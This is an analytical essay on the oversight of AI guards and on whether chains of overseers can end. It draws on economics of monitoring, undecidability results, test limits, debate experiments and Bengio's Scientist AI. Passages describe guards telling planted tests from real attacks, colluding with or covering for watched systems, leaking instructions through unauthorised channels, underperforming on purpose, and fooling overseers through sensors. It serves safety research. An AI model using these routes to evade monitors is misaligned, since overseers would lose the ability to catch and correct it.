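Operators could deal with a guard that raises no alarm much more easily if they knew what it had noticed. Interpretability research tries to find this out by examining the activity inside a network. If a guard approves a dangerous action and its internal activity shows that it recognised the danger, the problem is its loyalty. If its activity shows no trace of the danger, it is more likely that the guard couldn't recognise the danger or that the interpretability tool couldn't detect that it had.

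Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic has shifted its research in this direction. Most monitoring now relies on what a model writes, including its reasoning, as the METR investigation did. This writing may reveal less in future, because models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

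Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They may still be useful as a backup to other defences, because they draw on evidence that the guard doesn't choose to give. If such a monitor caught half of what got past the copy and the independent guard in the earlier example, and its failures were unrelated to theirs, the share of dangerous actions that succeed would fall from about 7% to 3.6%.

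These tools are harder to use on guards than on ordinary agents. Internal activity related to deception is a warning sign in an agent that is updating a server, but in a guard it may only mean that the guard is doing its job of checking whether other systems are deceptive. Operators would have to compare what the guard appears to have detected with what it reported, case by case, and they would need a tool precise enough to distinguish a suspicion the guard considered and rejected from one it withheld.

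## Overseers of overseers, and whether the chain can end

Operators who doubt a guard's loyalty can set a second guard to watch it, but then they have to ask whether the second guard is loyal, and the same goes for a third. If every overseer needs another as trustworthy as itself, the chain either never ends or ends with an overseer that nobody has checked. This regress is the usual support for the objection's fourth premise, that showing a guard to be trustworthy is the alignment problem again.

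A regress of overseers does no harm if it ends at something reliable. The chain might end at something much easier to check than a capable AI, or the overseers might keep one another honest without a final overseer. Economists have studied both possibilities since the 1970s, because firms and governments face the same regress whenever they pay somebody to watch somebody else.

### Paying the monitor

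Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the business. They argued that a foreman who keeps whatever is left after wages has a strong reason to notice idle workers, so nobody needs to watch the foreman. Rahman (2010), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, replies that wages reduce what the foreman keeps, so he may gain by falsely reporting that workers were idle. An AI guard has no use for profits, but a developer could reward it in training whenever the company came to no harm. That works only for harms the developer can see, and companies want a guard largely for the harms that people would miss.

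Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied what happens when the monitor and the worker can make a private deal. In one example, a factory owner cannot tell good parts from faulty ones and hires an engineer to inspect a sample. If the engineer earns the same wage whatever the report, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything the engineer sees for that wage. But the owner wants to pay the worker less when there are many faults, so the worker has a reason to offer the engineer a favour for leaving some out of the report. Once such favours are possible, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

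Tirole expects most of these favours to be non-monetary, and argues that organisations respond to them with short postings, outside consultants and impersonal rules. A company could imitate short postings by giving each case to a new copy of the guard with no memory of the system it is judging. This would prevent a long exchange of favours, but it would do less to stop models from protecting another AI without getting anything in return.

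In his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz arranged the guardians in a circle. B watches A, C checks how well B watches A, and A checks C, so there is no last guardian. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that each member of the circle has some power over the one who checks it, which makes collusion easier.

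### The money missing from the till

Rahman ends the chain with a test. Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till, so she pays Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob will invent them, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none.

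Suppose that counting costs Bob $1 worth of effort and that Ann takes money on 10% of nights. She pays him $20 when he correctly reports a mismatch and $2.22 when he correctly reports none. If he counts, he earns an average of $4 a night, or $3 after the effort. If he gives the same report every night without counting, he averages about $2, whichever report he chooses, so he does better by counting. The prize has to be larger when tests are rarer. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, she would have to pay about $200 for each mismatch to keep the same incentive.

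Employers use such tests widely. Rahman mentions airport inspectors whose screens sometimes show a superimposed picture of a bomb, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who handed them in.

Rahman argues that laziness Ann's tests cannot reveal does no harm, so it does not continue the regress. Suppose Bob finds an easier way to count that produces the same reports as proper counting whatever anyone does with the till. It exposes thefts just as well, so Ann has no reason to mind. The same is true of any even easier way that she cannot distinguish from that one. Bob has only a finite number of ways to act, so this sequence ends, and nobody has to monitor what remains.

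Some of this suits AI guards well. Operators can test a guard thousands of times a day, and the tests need not be dangerous. Rahman points out that the planted act could be as harmless as a worker changing the colour of his socks, as long as the monitor can find out only by looking.

Other assumptions are much less safe. Bob cannot tell Ann's withdrawals from a waiter's theft, but a capable guard may be able to tell a planted attack from a real one. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann takes nothing, she pays Bob only if he reports no mismatch. Bob will still report the mismatch as long as most mismatches are Ann's doing. But if he could recognise a real theft, he would earn more by keeping quiet about it. Operators who rewarded a guard this way could end up training it to report only their own tests.

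Rahman's argument about undetectable laziness also requires tests that cover everything the workers might do. Ann needs to think of only one crime, but operators can plant only the kinds of attack they can imagine. A guard that passes every test may still miss or conceal a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant.

The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction, as Rahman acknowledges. Strulovici adds that the contract is open to corruption between the owner and the worker. With an AI guard, the watched system that carries out the planted attacks could leak the instruction to the guard. OpenAI's agents showed how readily AI systems can open an unauthorised channel.

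Finally, the monitor's reward has to outweigh whatever it could gain by misbehaving. Ann can set Bob's pay because she has a good idea of what he wants and what his effort is worth to him. The makers of a trained monitor are still trying to find out what it wants, if it wants anything. If it shares a goal with the system it watches, they may be unable to offer a large enough reward.

### A chain of corruptible monitors

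Strulovici's own model shows how much a chain of monitors depends on preventing private deals. One agent may commit a crime, a second may investigate it, a third may investigate whether the second made up the accusation, and so on without end. Investigations take effort and sometimes fail. Nobody values honesty for its own sake, and any monitor who catches another in a lie can take a bribe to hide it.

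A liar would pay a monitor up to the amount of the fine to keep quiet, so the reward for exposing a lie must be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward tempts monitors to make up accusations, so the fine for a false accusation must be larger still. A monitor facing that larger fine would pay the next monitor more to keep quiet, so the next reward must also be larger, and so on up the chain.

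Suppose an investigation costs 1, succeeds 80% of the time, and nobody can pay a reward above 10. On Strulovici's formula, each reward must then be at least 2% larger than the one before, so a reward that starts at 1 passes the limit after 114 steps. A monitor whose own overseer will not investigate has no reason to investigate either, so the failure at that point spreads back to the first monitor. Strulovici concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians if rewards are limited and neighbours in the chain can bribe each other.

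This is the closest economics comes to supporting the fourth premise, because it suggests that some overseer in the chain must be honest for reasons other than reward. But a short chain with one reliably honest overseer at the end would not need ever larger rewards, even if every other monitor were corruptible. The proof also assumes that investigations sometimes fail, so it would not apply to a check that never misses.

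### Why no program can check every program

A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 limits what any checker can find out about a program, however much effort goes into checking. Economists, by contrast, generally assume that a monitor who makes the effort can find out what happened.

Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program is safe. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X with no outside effects and then, if X finishes, does something dangerous. The new program is safe exactly when X never finishes, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether X finishes. Because this works for every X, the checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

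The same construction works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by reading it.

Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that must be right about every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe. For instance, they can easily verify a guard that approves a command to a power line only if the number in the command is below a fixed limit. A checker may also handle many programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest. Such a checker is useful to the makers of a guard because they can choose a design that it can handle.

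### Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that the regress of overseers never ends. In the proof, a general AI is a system that can carry out any computation and keep rewriting itself without limit.

Even if somebody has certified today's version of a single system as safe, the overseer needs to know about the next one. Gumbau Mezquita therefore considers whether a program keeps the same safety status after its next rewrite. If programs that behave alike still behave alike after rewriting, this is also a property of a program's behaviour. If the rewriting also makes at least one safe program unsafe and leaves at least one program's status unchanged, Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status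 will stay the same after the next rewrite.

A supervisor that inspects only part of the AI's behaviour can miss a change elsewhere. For example, if it checks the AI's responses to a fixed list of inputs, a rewrite could leave those responses the same but make the response to an unlisted input dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an adequate supervisor must be able to represent everything the AI can compute, which makes it a general AI too. If it also rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will continue to supervise correctly. Another supervisor above it would have the same problem. However many supervisors are added, nothing certifies the one at the top, and every certification below depends on it.

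The mathematics is fairly simple, but several of its assumptions do not fit a guard. Many ordinary programs can carry out any computation. An interpreter, which runs other programs one instruction at a time, can do this without goals or judgement of its own. A supervisor may therefore need to be a general-purpose computer without needing to be a general intelligence, and only a general intelligence would bring back the alignment problem.

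The proof also assumes that the supervisor rewrites itself, which its operators can forbid. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certificate can last once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, but calls such a system narrow. Narrowness would be a serious limitation in an AI that does research, but a supervisor can stay the same while the system it watches changes. If that system becomes too capable for it, the operators can install a new fixed supervisor and check it from the beginning.

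The proof doesn't rule out verifying a particular guard, even one that rewrites itself. Undecidability means that no single method can correctly answer every question in an infinite set. Whether one given guard will remain sound is a single question, and somebody may find a proof that settles it. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe and that how a particular system behaves is an empirical matter.

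The theorem also concerns certainty, but operators can benefit from much less. If a second guard cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 10% to 2%, the operator is safer even though nobody has certified that guard. The proof is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal safety checker, but it does not show that verifying a guard is as hard as aligning the AI it watches.

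### Systems that always stop

Real computers are finite, and a designer can force a program to stop after a set time. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting AI to systems that are guaranteed to halt. As Gumbau Mezquita presents the argument, an overseer could in principle check such a system on every input in a finite range, so the halting problem would no longer be an obstacle.

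Gumbau Mezquita has two replies. The first uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Checking one finite machine is possible in principle, but a self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many others, and no general procedure covers them all. The second is that checking even one machine may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10^44 positions.

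For a guard, the practical reply is much stronger than the theoretical one. A buyer wants to know about one guard on one set of machines, and operators can keep it from changing into a different one, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not prevent them from checking it. The practical problem is the number of possible inputs. If the guard bases each decision on 30 yes-or-no readings from a power station, there are about a billion combinations, and a computer can try them all. But if it reads a 1,000-bit message, about 125 characters of text, there are about 10^301 possibilities, and no computer could ever try more than a tiny fraction of them.

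A single mathematical proof can cover every message a guard could receive, if the guard is simple enough for someone to find that proof. Melo and colleagues are right that the halting problem does not apply to finite systems, but this helps little with a large neural network that reads ordinary text. Limiting what a guard has to read helps its makers much more than guaranteeing that it will halt.

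### What a test can certify

Operators who cannot prove a guard is sound have to test it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out what one system can learn by testing another, starting from the differences each can perceive.

Suppose an examiner can tell red from orange but sees every red as the same. A system that can tell crimson from scarlet can pretend to have the examiner's eyesight by ignoring the difference. But a system that can't tell red from orange has to give the same answer to both, and an examiner who tries both will notice. Mahran proves that a pass can show that a system discerns at least a certain amount, but never that it discerns no more than that. Harder questions don't help, because the limit comes from what the examiner can perceive.

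Mahran's strictest version is an "echo test", in which the examiner sends an item and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that item. No other test the examiner can grade would certify more about what the system can tell apart.

This is a serious problem for developers who want to show that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, since they need an upper limit on what it can do. Operators of a guard are better off because they mainly need a lower limit. Good tests can show that a guard is able to tell dangerous changes from harmless ones. But the guard may still notice a danger and not report it. Mahran stresses that discernment is necessary for doing a task well but does not guarantee it.

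These limits apply to tests of behaviour, but developers can also experiment on the system itself. Mahran discusses work by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of language models. When a model was told to underperform, the noise raised its score significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the model's ability. The makers of a guard can run such experiments, but customers who only rent it usually cannot.

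Mahran also shows how several sources of evidence can limit deception. Suppose an AI maintains a data centre and reports on its own work, and the operators have a power meter and a network log that the AI cannot influence.

| What the AI did | Power meter | Network log |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted a server | Brief drop | Quiet |
| Ran a routine check | Steady | Quiet |
| Installed an update | Steady | Busy |
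| Copied customer records to an outsider | Steady | Busy |

If the AI has copied the records, it cannot credibly claim to have restarted a server or run a routine check, because the instrument readings would contradict it. It can credibly claim to have installed an update, because that would produce the same readings on both instruments as copying the records. A counter that showed whether data was coming in or going out would reveal the lie, but a second power meter would not.

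Mahran proves that a system controlling one channel can hide only what all the other channels miss, provided that the operators compare the channels for consistency and the system cannot interfere with the channels it does not control. An extra monitor helps operators tell more cases apart only if it separates two cases that the existing monitors cannot.

The traffic counter only has to work and stay out of the AI's reach, and engineers can check both by ordinary means. It does not have to be more intelligent than the AI, and it has no loyalty to verify. A chain of overseers can therefore end at such an instrument whenever its measurement settles the question. This goes against the fourth premise, but only for dangers that leave a measurable trace.

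### A weak judge and two strong debaters

No instrument can measure whether a research plan is wise or an argument for an AI's safety is sound, so somebody has to judge. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one such method, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner.

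Rivalry between agents can provide a check that a second opinion does not. The author who wanted the cheapest tour of ten cities gained nothing when a second agent vouched for the first, but could offer the second agent a prize for finding a cheaper route. If it finds one, the author can add up the fares and see that the first agent was wrong, without trusting either agent. If it finds none, that is some evidence for the first agent's claim, though not proof.

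Irving and colleagues make the same point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. The same judge could settle every question in PSPACE, a class most researchers believe is much larger, by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE includes questions about who can force a win in many board games. The judge could never examine all the possible games, but only has to watch the debaters play one game with their best moves and see who wins.

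Real debaters miss flaws, and two that have agreed to cooperate will not expose each other. Still, debate helped judges in the experiments reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that neither debater could fake. They would not have such evidence in a dispute about what an AI might do next year.

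Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They used four contests: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. They rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 91%. They also calculated how likely oversight is to succeed in a chain where each system, once its overseer trusts it, oversees a stronger one.

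| Contest | Estimated success of the chain across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. The models in these games are now old, so the exact figures probably do not carry over to a guard in a company. But the rates differed greatly between games, which suggests that no single figure could describe how well weak overseers control strong systems. An organisation would have to measure this for the task its own guard performs.

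### Whether small steps are easier

A long chain of overseers needs each step to be very reliable. If each of five overseers has a 95% chance of correctly checking the next one, and a single failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to be about 99% reliable.

Advocates of such chains hope that smaller steps will be much safer. An AI may be able to check a successor slightly more capable than itself even if people could not check the final system directly. Whether this helps depends on how fast the chance of failure falls as the steps get smaller. Suppose an overseer that covers the whole capability gap in one step fails 40% of the time. The table shows the chance that the chain succeeds under three assumptions.

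| Number of steps | Failure falls in proportion to the size of the step | Failure falls with the square of the size | As in the previous column, but each handover adds a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 66% | 92% | 83% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% | 65% |

Dividing the gap into smaller steps achieves very little if the risk at each step falls only in proportion to the step's size. If the risk falls with the square of the size, many small steps are far better than one large one. But even a small fixed risk at each handover can cancel the benefit when there are too many steps, and the best chain is then of intermediate length. Later overseers could reduce the overall risk by catching earlier overseers' mistakes, provided those mistakes had not already damaged the later overseers' judgement.

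Yudkowsky objects that the main difficulty is recognising correct solutions, not the size of the steps. People can train a system to solve a problem if they can recognise a correct solution, but otherwise training rewards whatever convinces them. If a panel always gives its essay prize to the most reassuring entry, a system trained on the panel's choices will write more reassuring essays, but not necessarily truer ones. An AI judge that learned from the same panel would pass the mistake on to the next system, however small the step between them.

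The objection goes too far if taken as a strict rule. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models usually did better than their teachers. The strong models already had relevant knowledge, which imperfect teaching could bring out. But they fell well short of what they could achieve when trained on correct answers, and the researchers could measure this shortfall only because they had those answers. Without them, the researchers could not have told whether a strong model had surpassed its teacher or had learned to give answers the teacher would rate highly.

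The same difficulty may arise for an AI that judges safety research, because its trainers may have no correct answers to compare its verdicts with. A guard's task can be much easier to learn. If a guard wrongly approves a change to a server, the server may crash within the hour, giving the guard's trainers a clear mistake to correct. But a mistake in approving the design of a more capable AI may not be discovered until that AI is in use.

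## Guards trained to predict without having goals

A power meter can be the last in a chain of overseers because it has no loyalty to check. Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI guard with the same advantage. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. The guard would not need good values as long as it had no goals and reported its estimates honestly. People would decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts that the system could predict whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle.

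If a guard can be trained to predict without having goals, the objection's fourth premise is false. To align an AI that acts, its makers have to get it to pursue the right things in situations they have never tried, whereas Bengio's guard only has to report its predictions. He told 80,000 Hours that safety then reduces to training a system to be honest. This helps only if training a system to be honest is easier than aligning an AI that acts.

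Researchers have long used the term "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) observes that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers, and might use them to trick people into giving it more control. The paper proposes two designs, one of which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A guard that returns "approve" or "block" is close to that design, and it cannot persuade people with written arguments. But it may return millions of these answers a year, and if it had a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal by choosing which dangerous actions to approve. Bengio plans to train the guard so that it never acquires a goal.

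### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Today's language models first learn to predict the next word of human text, and Bengio thinks they pick up human motives by imitating it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose labelling the text before training. They would label direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. A Flat Earth Society web page would then enter the data as a true statement about what the society wrote, without settling the shape of the Earth.

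The AI next has to explain these records. When it explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider that the claim is true, and it can also consider that the writer was mistaken or had something to sell. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a valve is safe. The manufacturer would call the valve safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the manufacturer's brochure raises the probability only to 54%. An independent laboratory passes 90% of safe valves and 10% of unsafe ones, so its favourable report then raises the probability to 91%. The AI infers this from two records of what people wrote, without assuming that either claim is true.

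One part of the system, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for the data, and another part, the Predictor, gives each a probability. The Predictor can answer a question immediately or average over several sets of suggested explanations. If it averages, operators can read the explanations behind the answer.

Training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior. These are the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody acts on a prediction, a requirement LawZero calls consequence-invariance. If developers released several versions of a forecasting AI and kept the one that predicted bank failures most accurately, a version would do very well if its alarming announcements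 led customers to empty their accounts and made the banks fail. Under Bengio's rule, the developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but may not use them to choose among versions from the current run.

In the last step, the Predictor estimates the probability that an action proposed by another AI will cause some harm the designers have named, and the program around the Predictor blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The program checks the Predictor's own answers the same way. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure will work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer will lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

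The check on answers measures how much more risk comes from releasing an answer than from withholding it. This comparison makes sense when withholding is safe. When it is not, as on an electricity grid that needs a command within seconds, the designers would have to give the guard a safe fallback action.

### A bound on the risk

A guard will seldom be certain which theory of the world is right. Suppose one of the theories it is considering is right, but it doesn't know which. If it averages their estimates of harm, the wrong theories may outweigh the right one. If it always uses the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the danger, but a single implausible theory could block any action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that are likely enough to take seriously.

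In symbols, let *H* be the event that harm occurs, *x* the proposed action and its circumstances, *D* the data so far, τ\* the true theory and *S* the set of theories the guard takes seriously. The bound is

P(*H* | *x*, *D*, τ\*) ≤ the largest value of P(*H* | *x*, *D*, τ) for any theory τ in *S*.

The bound means that the true risk is no greater than the highest risk predicted by any theory in *S*. To choose the theories in *S*, the guard ranks all its theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

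Suppose an AI asks to delete old files from a company's server, and the guard blocks any action with a risk of harm above 0.05. The guard has three theories about what the files are for.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm | Probability × risk | Guard keeps the theory if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the files | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| A minor program uses them | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
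| The payroll system uses them | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The average risk is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.047, so a guard that used the average would allow the deletion. A guard that uses the highest estimate from any theory puts the risk at 0.4 and blocks it. But if α is greater than 0.1, this second guard drops the payroll theory, the highest remaining estimate is 0.02, and the guard allows the deletion.

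Under the bound's conditions, the guard cannot drop the payroll theory if its designers want reasonable confidence. A starting probability cannot exceed 1, so α must be smaller than δ. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1, and the guard always keeps the payroll theory when α is below 0.1. If the designers accepted only 50% confidence and the true theory had a starting probability of 0.3, they could set α at 0.14, which is high enough for the guard to drop the payroll theory.

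The guarantee holds because evidence rarely counts strongly against a true theory. If the true theory starts with probability *p*, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ*p* is at most δ. With *p* = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the chance that misleading data ever pushes its probability below 0.01 is at most 5%, so if α is below 0.01, the true theory stays in *S* with at least 95% probability.

The paper also gives a simpler rule for data that are independent samples from an unchanging source. The guard picks the theory with the largest product of probability and risk and uses that theory's risk estimate. The payroll theory has the largest product, 0.04, so this rule blocks the deletion too. But the rule is reliable only after the guard has seen an unspecified amount of data, and Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption of independent samples unrealistic.

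The researchers tested both rules in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns. The agent seeks high rewards, but a reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the game. The guard starts with 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards work. With a very small α, it rejected almost every action, so the agent avoided explosions but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed much like a guard that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and lower rewards and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent samples was about as cautious as a very small α. In this game, the only setting the researchers tested, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over the average it was meant to improve on.

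Approved risks also add up over many actions, just as a watched system's chances do over repeated attempts. At the server example's threshold of 0.05, 25 deletions that each barely passed would together have a 72% chance of causing harm at least once.

### If the true theory is missing

In the game, the researchers made sure that one of the 1,024 theories was true. In the real world, there is no guarantee that any of the guard's theories is true. Suppose the three theories about the files had predicted risks of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04, but the true risk was 0.9 because a hospital's computers also read those files, a fact missing from all three theories. The guard would approve the deletion, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the mistake.

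*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this condition brings back the original problem. Knowing that the bound applies requires knowing that the guard's world model (its representation of how actions lead to consequences) is good enough to predict harm. According to the essay, establishing this in an open-ended setting amounts to solving the safety problem that the bound was supposed to address.

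In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that the theories can include computer programs of any length, which covers every known scientific model. This makes it much more plausible that a true theory is among them, but it makes the cautious rule harder to use. The more theories there are, the less probability each can start with. One common scheme halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit, so a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen letters of text, starts at around 10^-30. To keep a true theory of that length with 95% confidence, α must be below about 4 × 10^-32. The guard then has to take into account almost any alarming theory that the data have not refuted, so it may block nearly everything. The 2024 paper lists this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

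No computer could examine all those programs anyway, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. In practice, the guard's reliability would depend on whether that approximation is accurate enough for the specific action being evaluated.

The essay is right that the bound does not remove the need to check the world model. But a poor world model is a gap in ability, which engineers can look for by comparing predictions with what happens. They already have good models of electricity grids to compare with the guard's. The essay's argument is much stronger against a guard that must predict what a new AI will do once thousands of companies are using it, because nobody has a good model of that.

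### How rare dangerous predictors are

The harm bound assumes that the guard calculates its probabilities honestly. A trained network only approximates the calculation, and it might be wrong in ways that happen to serve some purpose. The 2026 paper addresses that danger. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own blocking rule, would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The main theorem is

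chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The networks that training might start from can be sorted into groups with similar training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous network is at most one in a billion. If *C* were a trillion, the bound would be 1, so it would give no protection.

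The proof assumes that *C* is finite but does not establish how large *C* and *R* are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be directly computed in practice, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for thinking that both are small.

They expect *R* to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. In one example, a guard monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot could severely harm them all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. This is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

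That figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If one Predictor in 1,000 has learned to treat any calm and polite reply as harmless, it could make all 10,000 errors for that same reason, and *R* would then be closer to 10^-3 than to 10^-20,000. The Predictor wouldn't need a goal to make these errors, because the chatbot would only have to be polite to trigger them. An appendix to the paper allows for something like this, noting that dangerous networks could be much less rare if the harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that are common among networks with the same score.

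The argument about *C* is more important, because the rarity of dangerous networks is not enough protection on its own. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates this rarity with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10^-200. Yet programs beat the best human players, because their training rewarded winning. Networks that predict well are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is expected to find one.

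Dangerous Predictors could be rare because training never favours them. If no part of the training depends on the effects of predictions, a dangerous network can gain an advantage only by accident, for example if some trait that makes networks accurate also makes them dangerous. This is a good reason to expect a smaller *C* than in a system trained to achieve things in the world, but how much smaller is an empirical question. The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not confirm the claim even if it found none.

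The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, unless they add up to the kind of coordinated failure that makes a Predictor dangerous. It measures danger by what the data support, so even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a hazard if nothing in the data points to it.

### How goals could come back

A predictor can become part of an agent without being changed. Suppose someone writes a short program that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each of 1,000 business plans is to make money, and then carries out the most promising one. The Predictor still has no goals, but the combined system pursues money. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can stop people from adding such a program.

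Bengio intends to build an agent in roughly this way. He told 80,000 Hours that it would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover such agents, or several Predictors that interact. This is a smaller worry for a guard, because the program around it does little more than compare a number with a threshold, and it is written by a person, so other people can read it. The objection is stronger against the hope that building goalless predictors will leave the world with fewer dangerous agents.

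Some choices between outcomes are hard to avoid even without an agent. Suppose a published forecast of a 90% chance of a run on a bank would frighten customers into causing one, while a forecast of 2% would keep them calm. Either forecast would be accurate if the Predictor released it. A Predictor with no preferences has no reason to choose the better outcome, so the program around it must choose. The 2026 paper allows the program to pick the safer forecast using a rule that still reflects values, but one that people have written down and inspected.

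A more troubling problem is that a network may have goals even if its outputs are called predictions. Ordinary language models are also first trained to predict a fixed set of data, with no reward for the effects of what they write. Yet Bengio blames this stage for the human motives in today's models. By his own account, then, such training is not enough to prevent a network from having goals, so the labels that separate facts from claims must prevent it.

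A network trained to continue a schemer's letter has to produce what a schemer would write, while a Predictor that reads the letter as a record has to estimate whether the schemer's statements are true and why the schemer made them. To do this well, the Predictor still needs a detailed internal model of scheming, and nobody has shown that labeling the letter as a record reliably keeps that model from influencing the network's other answers. The 2026 paper concedes that a hidden goal-seeking process could in principle exist inside the Predictor. It argues that such a process would either appear in the explanations, where people could find it, or have to keep up a pattern of errors that training penalizes. Operators would have to check the explanations and test for such errors.

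### The diamond in the vault

Even a guard with no goals might answer a different question from the one its operators think they are asking. The 2024 paper describes two theories that make the same predictions about everything except harm. In one, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. If even one record is wrong, the data favour the theory about records.

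Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this difficulty "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. Its owners see the diamond only through a camera, so a thief could take it and fool them by putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI predicts events in the vault in great detail and may represent somewhere in its network that the diamond is gone, and the owners want it to tell them so.

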